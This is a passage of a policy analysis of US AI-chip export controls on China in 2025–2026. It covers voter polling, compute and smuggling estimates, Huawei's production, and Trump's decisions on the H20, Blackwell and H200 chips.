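The year's events count against the claim that controls stop the United States and China from talking. They don't show that the two countries could agree on limits while the controls last, which is what the critics care about most. So far the two have a channel for communication, somewhat like the 1963 hotline, but no limits like the 1972 missile caps. The public resistance to limits has come from the United States, which is ahead. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The argument about the terms of a deal predicts this, although Xi risks little by endorsing coordination when his own labs are behind. China also wants the United Nations to be the main forum for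 AI governance, a spokesman said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

The January concession may have helped create the goodwill for the talks, as a critic could argue, but Beijing does not seem to have valued it highly, since Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s. The chip bills in Congress will be a harder test, because Trump can withdraw a BIS rule as part of a bargain with Xi but could not repeal a statute. He expects to meet Xi again in Miami in mid-December.

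### What Republican voters said about a deal

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has backed both chip controls and talks with Beijing, so it has a stake in showing that they are compatible. In May 2026 it hired the polling company Morning Consult to ask Republican voters about a deal. Morning Consult interviewed 750 of them from May 8 to 10, with a margin of error of 4 points. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) gives the full wording and results.

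Respondents were told that Trump could sit down with China and "force them to agree to American rules on artificial intelligence", such as stopping terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, never letting AI control nuclear weapons, and making sure that America sets the global standard. Negotiating such an agreement was strongly supported by 47 percent and somewhat supported by 30 percent, while 9 percent were opposed and 14 percent were unsure.

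ARI's press release *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*, written by Rocco, reported that 77 percent of respondents supported the idea of Trump "directly negotiating a set of rules on AI with China". The release omits that the poll question described forcing China to accept American rules. Respondents approved something closer to a Chinese surrender, at no cost to American companies. The poll is reasonable evidence that Republican voters would not punish Trump for meeting Xi about AI, but it does not show whether they would accept a limit that applied equally to both countries. In a July survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 54 percent of Republicans said it was important for the United States to be the leader in AI, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. An equal limit would probably be much harder to sell to Republicans than the deal described in ARI's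 poll.

### "Beat China" as an argument against safety rules

Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America (not to be confused with David Sacks), told Transformer it is an "open secret" in Washington that people who "attach the word China to anything" can get it done. This tactic helps explain why safety advocates have had more success with chips than with most of their other causes. It also works for their opponents, who used it first. In 2018, four years before the chip controls, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting innovation in areas like facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

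Transformer gives several later cases:

- In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of powerful models before release. A website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI."
- In 2025, the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race with China. Its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead.
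- After Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, David Sacks said that DeepSeek's new model proved him right, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same.
- Leading the Future, a political fund started by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favor its agenda and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority."

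The critics are right that opponents of safety rules use this argument at both the state and federal levels. It is harder to establish whether the argument changed any decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but the main reason he gave was that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. The Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order months before DeepSeek's model came out. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails in September 2026 is better evidence that the argument had an effect, because he gave American leadership as his reason.

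The alliance with the hawks is probably not to blame either. The companies had been making the argument for years, and some of the people who use it most, including David Sacks, want to sell China more chips. They would keep using it even if every safety group stopped supporting export controls.

The alliance limits how safety advocates can answer the objection that safety rules would help China catch up in AI. Someone who has told a senator that China must not catch up can still argue, as Scott Alexander does, that safety testing costs too little to affect the race, but can hardly add that the race is exaggerated. The argument about testing is enough to defend modest rules, but not the long pause in development that some in the movement want, because the United States would lose its lead during a long pause.

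Voters may be less receptive to the argument than politicians. In ARI's poll, 83 percent of Republicans were worried that foreign adversaries, criminals or terrorists could exploit advanced AI, and 71 percent wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems. Many of them apparently see testing as protection against foreign enemies. Eighty-one percent said the government should be able to delay the release of a system that experts judged a serious cyber or biological threat. However, ARI chose the questions, and it did not ask voters whether they would accept a smaller lead over China in return for safety.

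Race language may do similar damage in China. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for guardrails. That is one remark, relayed secondhand. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, complains more broadly that the race framing leaves less room for "more meaningful policy and engagement."

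### Whether anyone has to win

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, raised the third objection in a comment on Zvi's defense of the diffusion rule. Zvi had written that a government determined to win the race should at least try to win it. Ngo asked why that was the least anyone could do, when it looked like the opposite of what would promote international cooperation. He told a joke about three prisoners sent to the guillotine. The blade jams for the first two, and the crowd lets them go. The third, an engineer, looks up and tells the executioners what is wrong with it.

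Ngo calls this mistake "jumping down the slippery slope". People who think in abstractions see that a situation tends toward a bad outcome, come to regard it as inevitable, and then get annoyed with anyone who is failing to bring it about. One of his two other examples was *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, also formerly of OpenAI, urged the United States to build enormous data centers to beat China. The other was safety researchers' work on measuring AI's capabilities, which they excuse by saying the labs ought to be doing it anyway.

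Another commenter, orthonormal, replied that Zvi himself opposes the race and was only showing readers who favor it that their own goal also calls for chip limits. This clears Zvi of inconsistency but does not address Ngo's worry about the effect on those readers. If the argument persuades them, they will still want to win the race as much as before, and will know better how to do it.

Thane Ruthenis went further than Ngo and welcomed American blunders. He argued that even a mistake that sends chips to other countries might be good, because those countries would use them less effectively or for something other than human-level AI. He would rather have, say, three more years before such AI arrives than bet on American companies being more careful than their rivals.

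The arithmetic is unkind to this as a way of gaining time. Suppose that the United States has ten units of compute and China has one, and that one American unit goes to China. With frontier compute growing fourfold a year, American labs lose about four weeks:

log(10/9) / log 4 ≈ 0.076 years

The ratio of American to Chinese computing power falls from 10 to 4.5, which shortens the American lead by about seven months. At a growth rate of fourfold a year, Washington would have to take away 63 of every 64 chips from American labs to set them back three years (4³ = 64). Selling chips to China is therefore a poor way to slow AI down, unless China would not use them to compete in AI.

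Ruthenis accepted that one argument for the controls was more solid. If the American government ever came to fear extinction from AI, Western control of the chips would make it easier to negotiate a ban with China or to enforce one. He would still give up that advantage for a delay of a few years, but chip sales on any likely scale would not produce one.

### China's aims and the time left

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies catastrophic risks from AI, calls the race toward decisive AI superiority a "dangerous fiction" and fears that people could make it true by acting on it. Transformer's article draws on a forthcoming paper he wrote with the article's author, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. The article sets out evidence that China is not racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI. The AI+ Initiative, Beijing's most comprehensive AI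 plan, does not mention AGI, and the five-year plan published in March 2026 refers only to exploring "development paths" toward it. Beijing has not pooled the country's compute for one large project, which a serious state effort would require. Its main planning agency compares AI to electricity and the steam engine.

If this is right, the controls antagonize a country that was mostly trying to improve its factories, and the developers to worry about are American. Ruthenis's bargain also looks better, because the chips sent to China would do little to speed up AGI. If it is wrong, or becomes wrong, a Chinese lab with enough chips could also lose control of a dangerous system. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI.

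China's behavior is problematic evidence for the critics because the export controls may be one reason that it is not racing. Ng told Transformer that Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so it would make little sense for them to bet everything on more compute. China's restraint might therefore end if the controls were removed. The critics would need evidence of what Beijing would do with plenty of chips, which it has never had.

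Many people on both sides of the argument within the safety movement think superintelligence could arrive within a few years. Supporters of the controls, including Amodei, believe denying chips matters most during that period. Critics worry that there may be only one chance to negotiate a pause, with no time to repair relations first. Both arguments are less persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence to take decades.

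Short timelines thus make the dispute matter more but don't settle it. More depends on China's aims, which could become clearer. If Beijing began gathering its companies' chips into a single AGI project, the critics' case would be much weaker. If it accepted real limits on its own labs while the American controls remained in force, the critics would have the agreement they wanted but could no longer claim that controls prevent one.

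## Whether chip limits slow Chinese AI

Supporters and critics of the controls in the safety movement both assume that China is short of AI chips. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 support this, although some involve a lot of guesswork. It is less clear how much the shortage has slowed Chinese AI, because Chinese models are much closer to American ones than one would expect from the chip counts.

### How much computing power each country has

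Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and the H100 does 1,979 trillion, so two Ascends count as roughly one H100. Like TPP, the unit doesn't account for memory or software, so it underrates the H20.

The newsletter ChinaTalk tried to count every chip China can use, whether it bought, smuggled, made or rented them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the spring of 2026, gives these figures:

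| Where the chips came from | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The legal and domestic figures come largely from company reports. The other two come from simulations that sample each unknown quantity thousands of times from a plausible range. A colleague working separately started from the computing power that Chinese models seem to need and also arrived at about 2.8 million. That agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk considers the number accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

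A total of 2.8 million would be about 14 percent of the world's 20 million. Other estimates are lower, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI hardware, found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled or rented chips. In October 2026, Epoch used customs records to estimate where chips had ended up since 2022, and its *Geopolitics of AI* gives 72 percent for the United States and about 10 percent for China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of about 7 to 1. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), a commentary that favors limited sales, put the ratio between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1.

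Chinese official figures are in a similar range. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) reports a national total of 788 million trillion 16-bit operations a second in June 2025, or about 800,000 H100s. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a government speech that gave twice that for the end of the year. If the speech also counted 16-bit operations, its total equals about 1.6 million H100s, a little below ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China.

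### What Nvidia and Huawei produce

The gap in new production is wider than the gap in existing chips. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips during the year and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so the totals in H100-equivalents are 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia.

Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, had made a similar comparison in December 2025. His *China's AI Chip Deficit* multiplied the chip speeds in each company's published plans by two guesses at the number of chips, one middling and one very generous. The Institute for Progress (IFP) made the lowest estimate, which David Feith used in his Senate testimony.

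| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's output | Compared with American output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million chips | Under 4 percent of Nvidia's, 6 percent at most |
| McGuire, middling | 1 million chips | Under 3 percent of Nvidia's |
| McGuire, generous | 2 million chips | About 4 percent of Nvidia's |
| IFP | Equal to 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300s | 1 to 2 percent of all American production |

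McGuire and IFP support strict controls, and analysts who share that view have underestimated Huawei before. The Commerce Department said in 2025 that China could make 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch now thinks Huawei alone made 800,000, the same number McGuire used in his generous scenario. But even an error that large would leave Huawei far behind.

Epoch based its estimate on memory supplies because high-bandwidth memory is the component Huawei lacks most. Half of the 1.5 million chips use a slower kind of memory that a Chinese company can supply. Another 430,000 use Korean memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before a 2024 ban or smuggled in afterwards, and 80,000 use memory smuggled in 2026. Only 240,000 contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The chips with foreign memory provide about two-fifths of Huawei's output, weighted by speed. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year.

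If Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. On very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, it could reach 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is still less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, Huawei's output would be about 3 percent of Nvidia's in 2028. *Escape Velocity*, from the technology consultancy Futurum, is more optimistic about China and expects its AI processors to stop depending on foreign suppliers in 2027 or 2028. It also calls processors "the hard one", because Chinese factories cannot buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines.

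### What chip sales would change

IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), published the day before Trump approved H200 sales, forecast that with no sales and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China. The higher figure assumes that labs make full use of the fast 4-bit arithmetic on Blackwell chips and that Huawei's chips have no equivalent. Huawei's Ascend 950 supports 4-bit arithmetic, so 49 is probably too high. With unlimited H200 sales, the United States would get 1.2 to 6.7 times as much as China, depending on how many chips Chinese companies wanted and how widely labs adopted 4-bit arithmetic.

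McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029. AI Frontiers thought the January rule could allow up to two million, which would still have more than doubled the number of chips in China, by ChinaTalk's count.

Hardly any H200 sales to China have gone through. According to Feith, China had not received a single H200 by April 2026, and Scott Bessent has since said that orders were few. The year has therefore been closer to the forecasts that assumed no sales, except that chip smuggling and rental continued.

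### What Chinese developers say

DeepSeek has said repeatedly that computing power is its biggest constraint, most formally in the December 2025 technical paper for its V3.2 model, as McGuire notes. Complaints became more specific after the remote access rule of November 2026. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, called the restrictions "unfortunate" and said the company's next model would take longer to train (Ganglani, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*, 2026). He expected domestic suppliers to catch up (Caixin, *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年*, 2026). Alibaba's chief executive warned that the company's AI cloud growth might slow from 53 percent to between 30 and 45 percent, and that a plan for 20 gigawatts of data centers might shrink until its own chips were ready (Sean, *Alibaba Cloud*, 2026).

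These executives have reasons to exaggerate. Lau was speaking as heavy AI spending cut into Tencent's profits, and a foreign embargo is a convenient explanation for disappointing results. A shortage also helps companies ask Beijing for subsidies or permission to import. But American hawks quote such remarks as proof that the controls work, which gives Chinese companies a reason to keep quiet. Telling shareholders to expect slower growth also hurts a company, so it is unlikely to do so just to make a point about American policy.

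Prices are better evidence of a chip shortage than companies' statements. Smuggled Nvidia chips have sold in China for up to twice the manufacturer's price, even though Nvidia will not service them. According to DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026), DeepSeek announced in the summer that it would double its prices at peak hours. Peak pricing is normal in cloud computing, but Chinese AI companies had been fighting a price war, and a company with spare chips would have little reason to drive customers away.

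The Chinese government has behaved differently from the companies. It blocked purchases of the H20 in 2025, which is odd if the country is desperate for chips. McGuire thinks this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get something better. Feith suggests that some officials wanted to force labs to use Huawei's chips. Either explanation is compatible with a real shortage if the government will accept slower progress now for a stronger chip industry later.

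### Why the models are closer than the chips

The computing power behind the best models grows fourfold a year, so by the formula used earlier, an advantage of 7 to 1 should put American models about 17 months ahead. The usual measures show a smaller lead. *US vs China*, a web page that collects statistics on the two countries, cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which found a gap of 2.7 percentage points between the best American and Chinese models, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. The current figure comes from Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and they may not notice a difference that matters a great deal in a week-long programming task.

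Assessments of particular models are less favorable. In October 2026 DeepSeek updated V4.1-Flash, a model whose weights anyone can download. Huxiu's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026) praised its programming and low cost but said it was no breakthrough at the frontier. The article compared it with Anthropic's and OpenAI's lighter, cheaper models and found no clear improvement on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of general reasoning. DeepSeek did not intend V4.1-Flash as its flagship, so the comparison is weak evidence about the best model the company could build.

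Several things allow a company with few chips to stay close. The simplest is that one model does not need a country's whole supply. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed would do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days:

100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶

A training run that used three times the computing power at which the diffusion rule would have controlled a model's weights would take under 4 percent of the 2.8 million chips in ChinaTalk's figure. A Chinese lab could manage such a run if it could get enough chips in one place. American labs can do many more runs of that size, and many more of the experiments that come before them.

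Distillation lets a lab skip some of those experiments because another developer has already paid to develop the stronger model. It is more useful for staying close behind the leading labs than for overtaking them. Feith told senators that Chinese labs distill on a large scale, and the White House acknowledged the problem in an April memo.

Chinese labs have also become very good at saving computation. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion weights but uses only about 8 billion of them for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, under 3 percent in either case. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes other ways Chinese companies adapted to the shortage, such as serving many users' requests in large batches. The controls may have encouraged these methods, but American labs can copy whatever DeepSeek publishes and run it on far more chips.

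Finally, Chinese companies need fewer chips to serve their customers than American companies do. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Chinese prices are lower, so this understates how much people use the models, but a company with fewer paying customers can use more of its chips for training. If AI agents make inference much more important, the chip shortage should hurt Chinese companies more. Alibaba's forecast of slower cloud growth may be an early sign of that.

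### Smuggled chips, rented chips and foreign tools

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch used two methods. For the first, it counted the chips in every indictment and news report about missing or diverted chips, then adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The total before adjustment was about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly nine-tenths of them from the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases. For the second, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each one handled. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000.

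Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which Epoch puts between 10 and 80 percent. If the 282,000 were all real, those rates would imply a total between 350,000 and 2.8 million. Later trade data provide a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the missing $3.2 billion was spent on chips at the prices in the Super Micro case, it would have bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents through that route alone. Given this, Epoch's median looks reasonable and the bottom of its range looks a little low.

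Rental may be the bigger leak, and most of it was legal until November 2026. ChinaTalk's figure of about a million includes a large cluster in Johor, Malaysia, which Oracle runs for ByteDance. The May 2026 post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the total at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, a wide range because cloud companies do not disclose the figure. For some months, Chinese companies may also have bought Blackwell chips outright for use abroad. Feith explains that the diffusion rule had absorbed the older ban on sales to their foreign subsidiaries, so the administration seems to have stopped enforcing the ban when it stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025. BIS said a year later that such sales needed a license.

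Chinese labs can probably use rented chips abroad for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this on the grounds that signals take too long to travel between countries, but the heavy traffic during training is between chips in the same data center, and the customer in China only has to send the data and collect the finished model. Lau's remark that Tencent's next model would take longer to train after the remote access rule also suggests that the company had been counting on chips abroad.

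Huawei has also had substantial foreign help. McGuire reports that TSMC made nearly three million pieces of Ascend silicon for the company in 2023 and 2024, after Huawei used a shell company to hide its involvement. Chinese firms still buy large amounts of chipmaking equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, and American toolmakers can ship some of their equipment from factories abroad. Huawei's long-term plan for making faster processors is to stack chips on top of one another, and the controls don't cover many of the machines used to do this. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of such machines, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent by the fourth quarter.

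ASML's most advanced lithography machines are the main exception. The Netherlands has kept them out of China since 2019, and Epoch thinks a Chinese substitute is unlikely before 2030. Until then the chipmaker SMIC will fit about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Feith calls this restriction the clearest success of export controls, and the evidence that it works is much better than the evidence for the controls on finished chips.

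### Whether the controls helped China's chip industry

Huawei's revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025, by Futurum's count. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, and attributed this to the halt in Nvidia's official exports. Tom's Hardware cites a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market could fall from 66 percent in 2024 to about 8 percent. American controls and Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips both contributed to the shift.

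The latest restrictions are having the same effect. Tencent is considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia chips to Chinese suppliers, according to Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives* (2026). TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance are also redirecting part of their planned 2027 Nvidia spending.

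RealClearMarkets' *The Soaring Cost of America's Failed Export Strategy* (2025) concludes from trends like these that the controls guaranteed the outcome they were meant to prevent. It predicts that SMIC's expansion will produce millions of AI chips a year without Western factories or designs. But the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip when the article came out, contained TSMC silicon and Korean memory. SMIC's wafers are also of limited use until China can make enough memory for them.

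The controls may have helped Huawei most in software. Nvidia improved CUDA partly by working with demanding customers, and Chinese labs that cannot get Nvidia chips now help Huawei improve its software in the same way. DeepSeek once tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips and failed, even with Huawei's engineers on hand. Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that by June 2026 Huawei chips had been used to refine a finished DeepSeek model, though Chinese chips still struggled with training from scratch. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has told investors that training on Chinese chips is a priority, and he expected Huawei to begin delivering suitable ones as early as the fourth quarter (The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*).

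DeepSeek calls the plan its biggest gamble, and Huxiu does not expect clear results before 2027 or 2028. The hard part is keeping tens of thousands of chips working together when some fail. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, consider Huawei's software already mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, but Epoch considers the software years behind CUDA. A successful training run would do more to settle this than further comparisons of specifications.

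Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing would have done this anyway. Feith points to solar panels, batteries, high-speed trains and drones, where China built leading industries without comparable American controls. King's College London notes that China set out in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, five years before the chip controls. It also mentions a $138 billion state fund for technologies including chips, but the fund is recent and could partly be a response to the controls.

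The reply is right about Beijing's intentions but doesn't explain why private companies changed suppliers. Tencent and Alibaba preferred Nvidia chips for as long as they could get them, and orders from companies like these fund Huawei's next chip. The controls on finished chips probably increased demand for Chinese ones, while the controls on lithography and memory limited how many China could make and how good they were. Huawei cannot meet existing demand, so extra demand does little to raise its output today. Extra demand will matter more once Chinese memory production grows, which is also when the controls on equipment will matter most.

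### What would have happened without the controls

Any estimate of how many chips China would buy without export controls is rough. McGuire says Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the controls. If Chinese companies bought a fifth of Nvidia's output in 2026, they would get 4.6 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output this year, plus smuggling at the 2025 rate of about 480,000, comes to less than 1.4 million. The Nvidia purchases would be 3.4 times as large, a gap equal to about 11 months of growth if frontier compute grows fourfold a year.

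That figure is probably too high as an estimate of the delay. It leaves out rented chips and assumes that Chinese companies would have had the money to buy the others. A fifth of Nvidia's chips at $40,000 each, roughly the price of a B300, would cost $47 billion. American cloud companies invest about seven times as much in AI data centers as Chinese ones. McGuire thinks the Chinese companies spend so little because they cannot get chips, but lower revenue from AI could also explain it. The two causes are hard to separate, since a company short of chips also has less to sell.

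The 2025 ban on selling H20 chips to China is the closest thing to an experiment. China had been buying H20s equivalent to about 45,000 H100s a quarter. In the three months after the ban, according to the Financial Times, smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips, which Epoch converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Those chips could have replaced all of the lost arithmetic capacity but only about an eighth of the lost memory bandwidth, because the H20s were so numerous and had so much bandwidth. The ban therefore probably hurt Chinese companies' ability to run models for users much more than their ability to train them. Some of the smuggling would have happened without the ban, so it did not fully replace even the lost arithmetic capacity.

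The remote access rule could be a better test. It took effect on a known date, and Lau has already said what he expects it to do. But if Tencent's next model is late, the cause will be harder to identify, because Huawei's new training chips are due at about the same time and switching to them could also delay it.

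## Trump's approvals of chip sales to China, 2025–2026

In July 2025, Trump reversed a ban on H20 sales to China that had lasted about three months. He left Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of his talks with Xi Jinping in October, and in December he approved sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. Hawks and safety advocates opposed selling any of these chips to China, so the decisions show fairly well how much they could influence a president who heard regularly from Nvidia. The effects of the decisions are harder to judge because Beijing blocked most of the sales that Trump allowed.

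### The H20 ban and its reversal

The leaders of the House Select Committee on China asked for limits on the H20 in January 2025, after DeepSeek's success drew attention to the chips that Chinese labs could still buy legally. On April 9, NPR reported that the White House had dropped a plan to restrict the chip after Jensen Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. The same day, the government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a license after all, citing the risk that the chips would be used in Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and commitments to suppliers.

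The hawks can reasonably claim credit for this decision. They had specifically asked for it, and the White House had fired David Feith, who ran the technology directorate at the NSC, less than a week earlier, so officials probably began preparing it while he was still there. But Trump was also raising tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 percent that week, so he had his own reasons to pressure Beijing.

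Those reasons weakened once Trump wanted a truce with China. China had restricted exports of the rare earth magnets that American factories need, and Howard Lutnick later tied the H20 to the deal that resumed those exports. Huang met Trump in July, and on July 14 Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licenses. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China, Clearing Nvidia and AMD* describes the reversal as quiet. Lutnick defended it by arguing that it would keep Chinese developers on the American AI stack, and said the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip.

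Twenty former officials and experts, including Matt Pottinger, wrote to Lutnick on July 28 asking him to restore the ban. They argued that the H20 was very good at inference, that Chinese companies badly needed that capacity, and that the chips would help China's military. The H20's high memory bandwidth did make it very good at inference. BIS began issuing the licenses eleven days after the letter.

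The letter was an unusually clear test of influence because it concerned one chip, went to the responsible official and asked for one remedy. The administration did the opposite of what it asked. But the letter came two weeks after the promise to Nvidia, and breaking that promise would have put the truce with Beijing at risk. Reversing a commitment Trump has already made is harder than influencing him beforehand, so the letter's failure is weaker evidence of what private advice might have done in June.

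In exchange for Trump's approval, Nvidia and AMD agreed in August to give the US government 15 percent of the revenue from the sales. Trump said he had first asked Huang for 20 percent. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia on July 31 over alleged security flaws in the H20, and Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October, of which the US government's share would be about $7.5 million.

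### Why Trump did not offer Blackwell

Nvidia also wanted to sell China a weakened Blackwell chip. Trump said in August that he might allow one with 30 to 50 percent less performance. In late October, on his way to meet Xi in South Korea, he said they would discuss Blackwell, but after the meeting on October 30 he said the subject had not come up.

The Wall Street Journal reported a few days later that Huang had pressed Trump to allow the sale and that senior officials had talked Trump out of it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Lutnick all advised against it, arguing that the sale would strengthen China's AI data centers and backfire on the United States. Lutnick's opposition is surprising, because he had defended the H20 in July and resisted new controls a year later.

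Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had published a memo on Blackwell sales that same month, and the Institute for Progress had published the projections of such sales that Scott Alexander later used. Anyone in the government who wanted to argue against Nvidia before the summit therefore had material they had lacked in July.

That does not show that the material mattered. The Journal credited three cabinet-level officials and did not mention ARI. Rubio had been a China hawk throughout his years in the Senate and did not need a memo to oppose the sale. The officials reportedly argued about Chinese computing power, but ARI, the Institute for Progress and other China hawks in Washington were all stressing the same point, so the overlap can't identify where the officials got it. An official citing the memo, or a record of a meeting about it, would be evidence of influence. Without that,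 ARI can say little more than that it argued for the outcome at the right time.

It is also unclear how much Trump gave up by refusing. If Xi did not ask for Blackwell, Trump lost nothing in the negotiations by withholding it. Beijing was telling Chinese companies at the time to avoid much weaker Nvidia chips.

The refusal to allow Blackwell sales is still the best candidate for a success in this period, mainly because it has lasted. Trump dropped the H20 ban within months, but he has kept Blackwell chips off the Chinese market through three further meetings with Xi, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. A B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H200, so the restriction has practical value even with H200 sales allowed. The credit belongs first to the officials. Hawks outside government, and the analysts they share with the safety groups, probably made it easier for those officials to hold their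 position, but there is little evidence that safety advocates made a separate contribution.

### The H200 approval

Five weeks after the summit, on December 8, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. He excluded Blackwell and its successor, Rubin. Freifeld and Alper reported that officials saw the H200 as a compromise between selling Blackwell chips and selling nothing, which the officials thought would help Huawei. The Blackwell refusal may therefore have made the H200 easier to approve, because Trump could grant Nvidia less than it had asked for.

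Huang had spent months lobbying for the H200 decision, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), and David Sacks made the case for it inside the White House. Opponents again had good figures, from the forecast the Institute for Progress had published the day before, and they attacked the decision as soon as it was public, but they did not stop the sale. Rubio, Greer and Lutnick had together opposed Blackwell sales in October, but no similar group seems to have blocked the H200.

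The critics may have had some effect on the conditions. In January, BIS first required exporters to certify that American customers would not have to wait for their chips, which was the central idea of a bill that hawks and safety groups had just failed to get through Congress. But the administration had its own reasons to protect American buyers, and no evidence links the condition to the bill's supporters.

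### Which chips qualify

In its January 2026 rule, BIS set ceilings of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second for memory bandwidth. Public specifications show that it fitted these ceilings closely to two products.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Below both ceilings? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 GB/s | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s | No |

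A chip with half the B200's performance would have a TPP of about 18,000 and a bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes a second, so the ceilings alone would not block it. BIS states in its summary that the rule covers only chips already on sale in the United States when it came out. The binding text does not repeat that date, but it limits exports of a product to half the amount American customers have received, so a chip designed only for China, with no American sales, could not be exported.

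Exporters must also report the speed of the links between chips, the memory in the package and peak power use. BIS had restricted chips with fast links in its 2022 rule, but it now sets no limit on any of these figures, so Chinese buyers get the full-speed version of the H200.

### The volume limit, the tests and the customer checks

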